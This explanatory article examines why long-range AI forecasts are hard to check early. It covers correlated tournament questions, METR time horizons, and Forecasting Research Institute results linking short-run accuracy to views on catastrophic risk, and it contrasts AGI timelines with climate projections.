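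If k questions are all correlated with one another by the same amount, r, they provide about as much information as this number of independent questions:

independent questions ≈ k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If 20 questions have a correlation (r) of 0.5 with each other, they are equivalent to only 1.9 independent questions. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 2 here. A forecaster who expects fast progress could therefore do well on all 20 questions because of one unexpectedly good model.

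The result can also depend on which models METR tests. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable systems, and at one point it had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Climate projections covering the same years are not independent tests either, but temperature measurements continue worldwide whether or not anyone releases a new model.

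### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The 2022 tournament, in which participants underestimated AI progress, is the best available evidence on whether short-run accuracy helps settle long-run disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes, then compared the groups' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

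The most accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of the risk from AI. If they had, that would have been some reason to prefer their view. However, the organisers compared accuracy over three years with beliefs about 2100, because nobody knows the outcomes for 2100 yet, so the result doesn't show whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over 80.

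The test may also have been too weak to detect a modest link. The most and least accurate groups of specialists and superforecasters differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. The educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions distinguished practised forecasters from the public much better than from one another.

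Short-run accuracy may also not carry over for a more basic reason, which is that forecasts can agree at first and diverge later. Suppose two forecasters both expect time horizons to double every four months for the next two years. One expects this pace to continue for the full decade, while the other expects the doubling time to rise to a year after the first two years. They will get identical scores for those two years. By the end of the decade, the first expects horizons to have grown about a billionfold and the second about 16,000-fold.

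More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Another 2030 question is about global surface temperature. Eight years of warming at 0.2°C per decade adds only 0.16°C, so a strong El Niño in 2030 could affect which temperature forecasts look best.

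### Waiting for 2040 and 2050

In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expected date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost.

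Even with that definition, the outcome depends on the panel's opinion, and members could disagree about whether a system qualifies. Checking the 2050 forecast may require waiting 24 years, about as long as it takes to distinguish warming of 0.20°C per decade from 0.25°C.

The panel's expectations for 2040 changed only slightly during nine months of rapid AI progress. Members rated AI's expected impact on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among members who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups may have already expected much of the progress, or thought it revealed little about AI's eventual effect on society, but the averages don't show which.

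Forecasters can check a long-range forecast early if it includes intermediate predictions. For example, a person who expects AGI in 2050 because they think AI will not handle eight-hour software tasks until 2030 would have to reconsider if AI handled them in 2027. But if AI reached that step in 2030 as predicted, it would not establish that AGI will follow 20 years later.

Climate scientists can't check their projections for 2050 until then, but they can already test the physics behind them. They have measured how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared, measured the drop in atmospheric water vapour after Pinatubo's eruption, and compared their models with evidence from the last ice age. AI researchers can test whether scaling laws predict the loss of a larger model, but they have no established theory that connects loss or a time horizon to the date when AI could do almost all office work.
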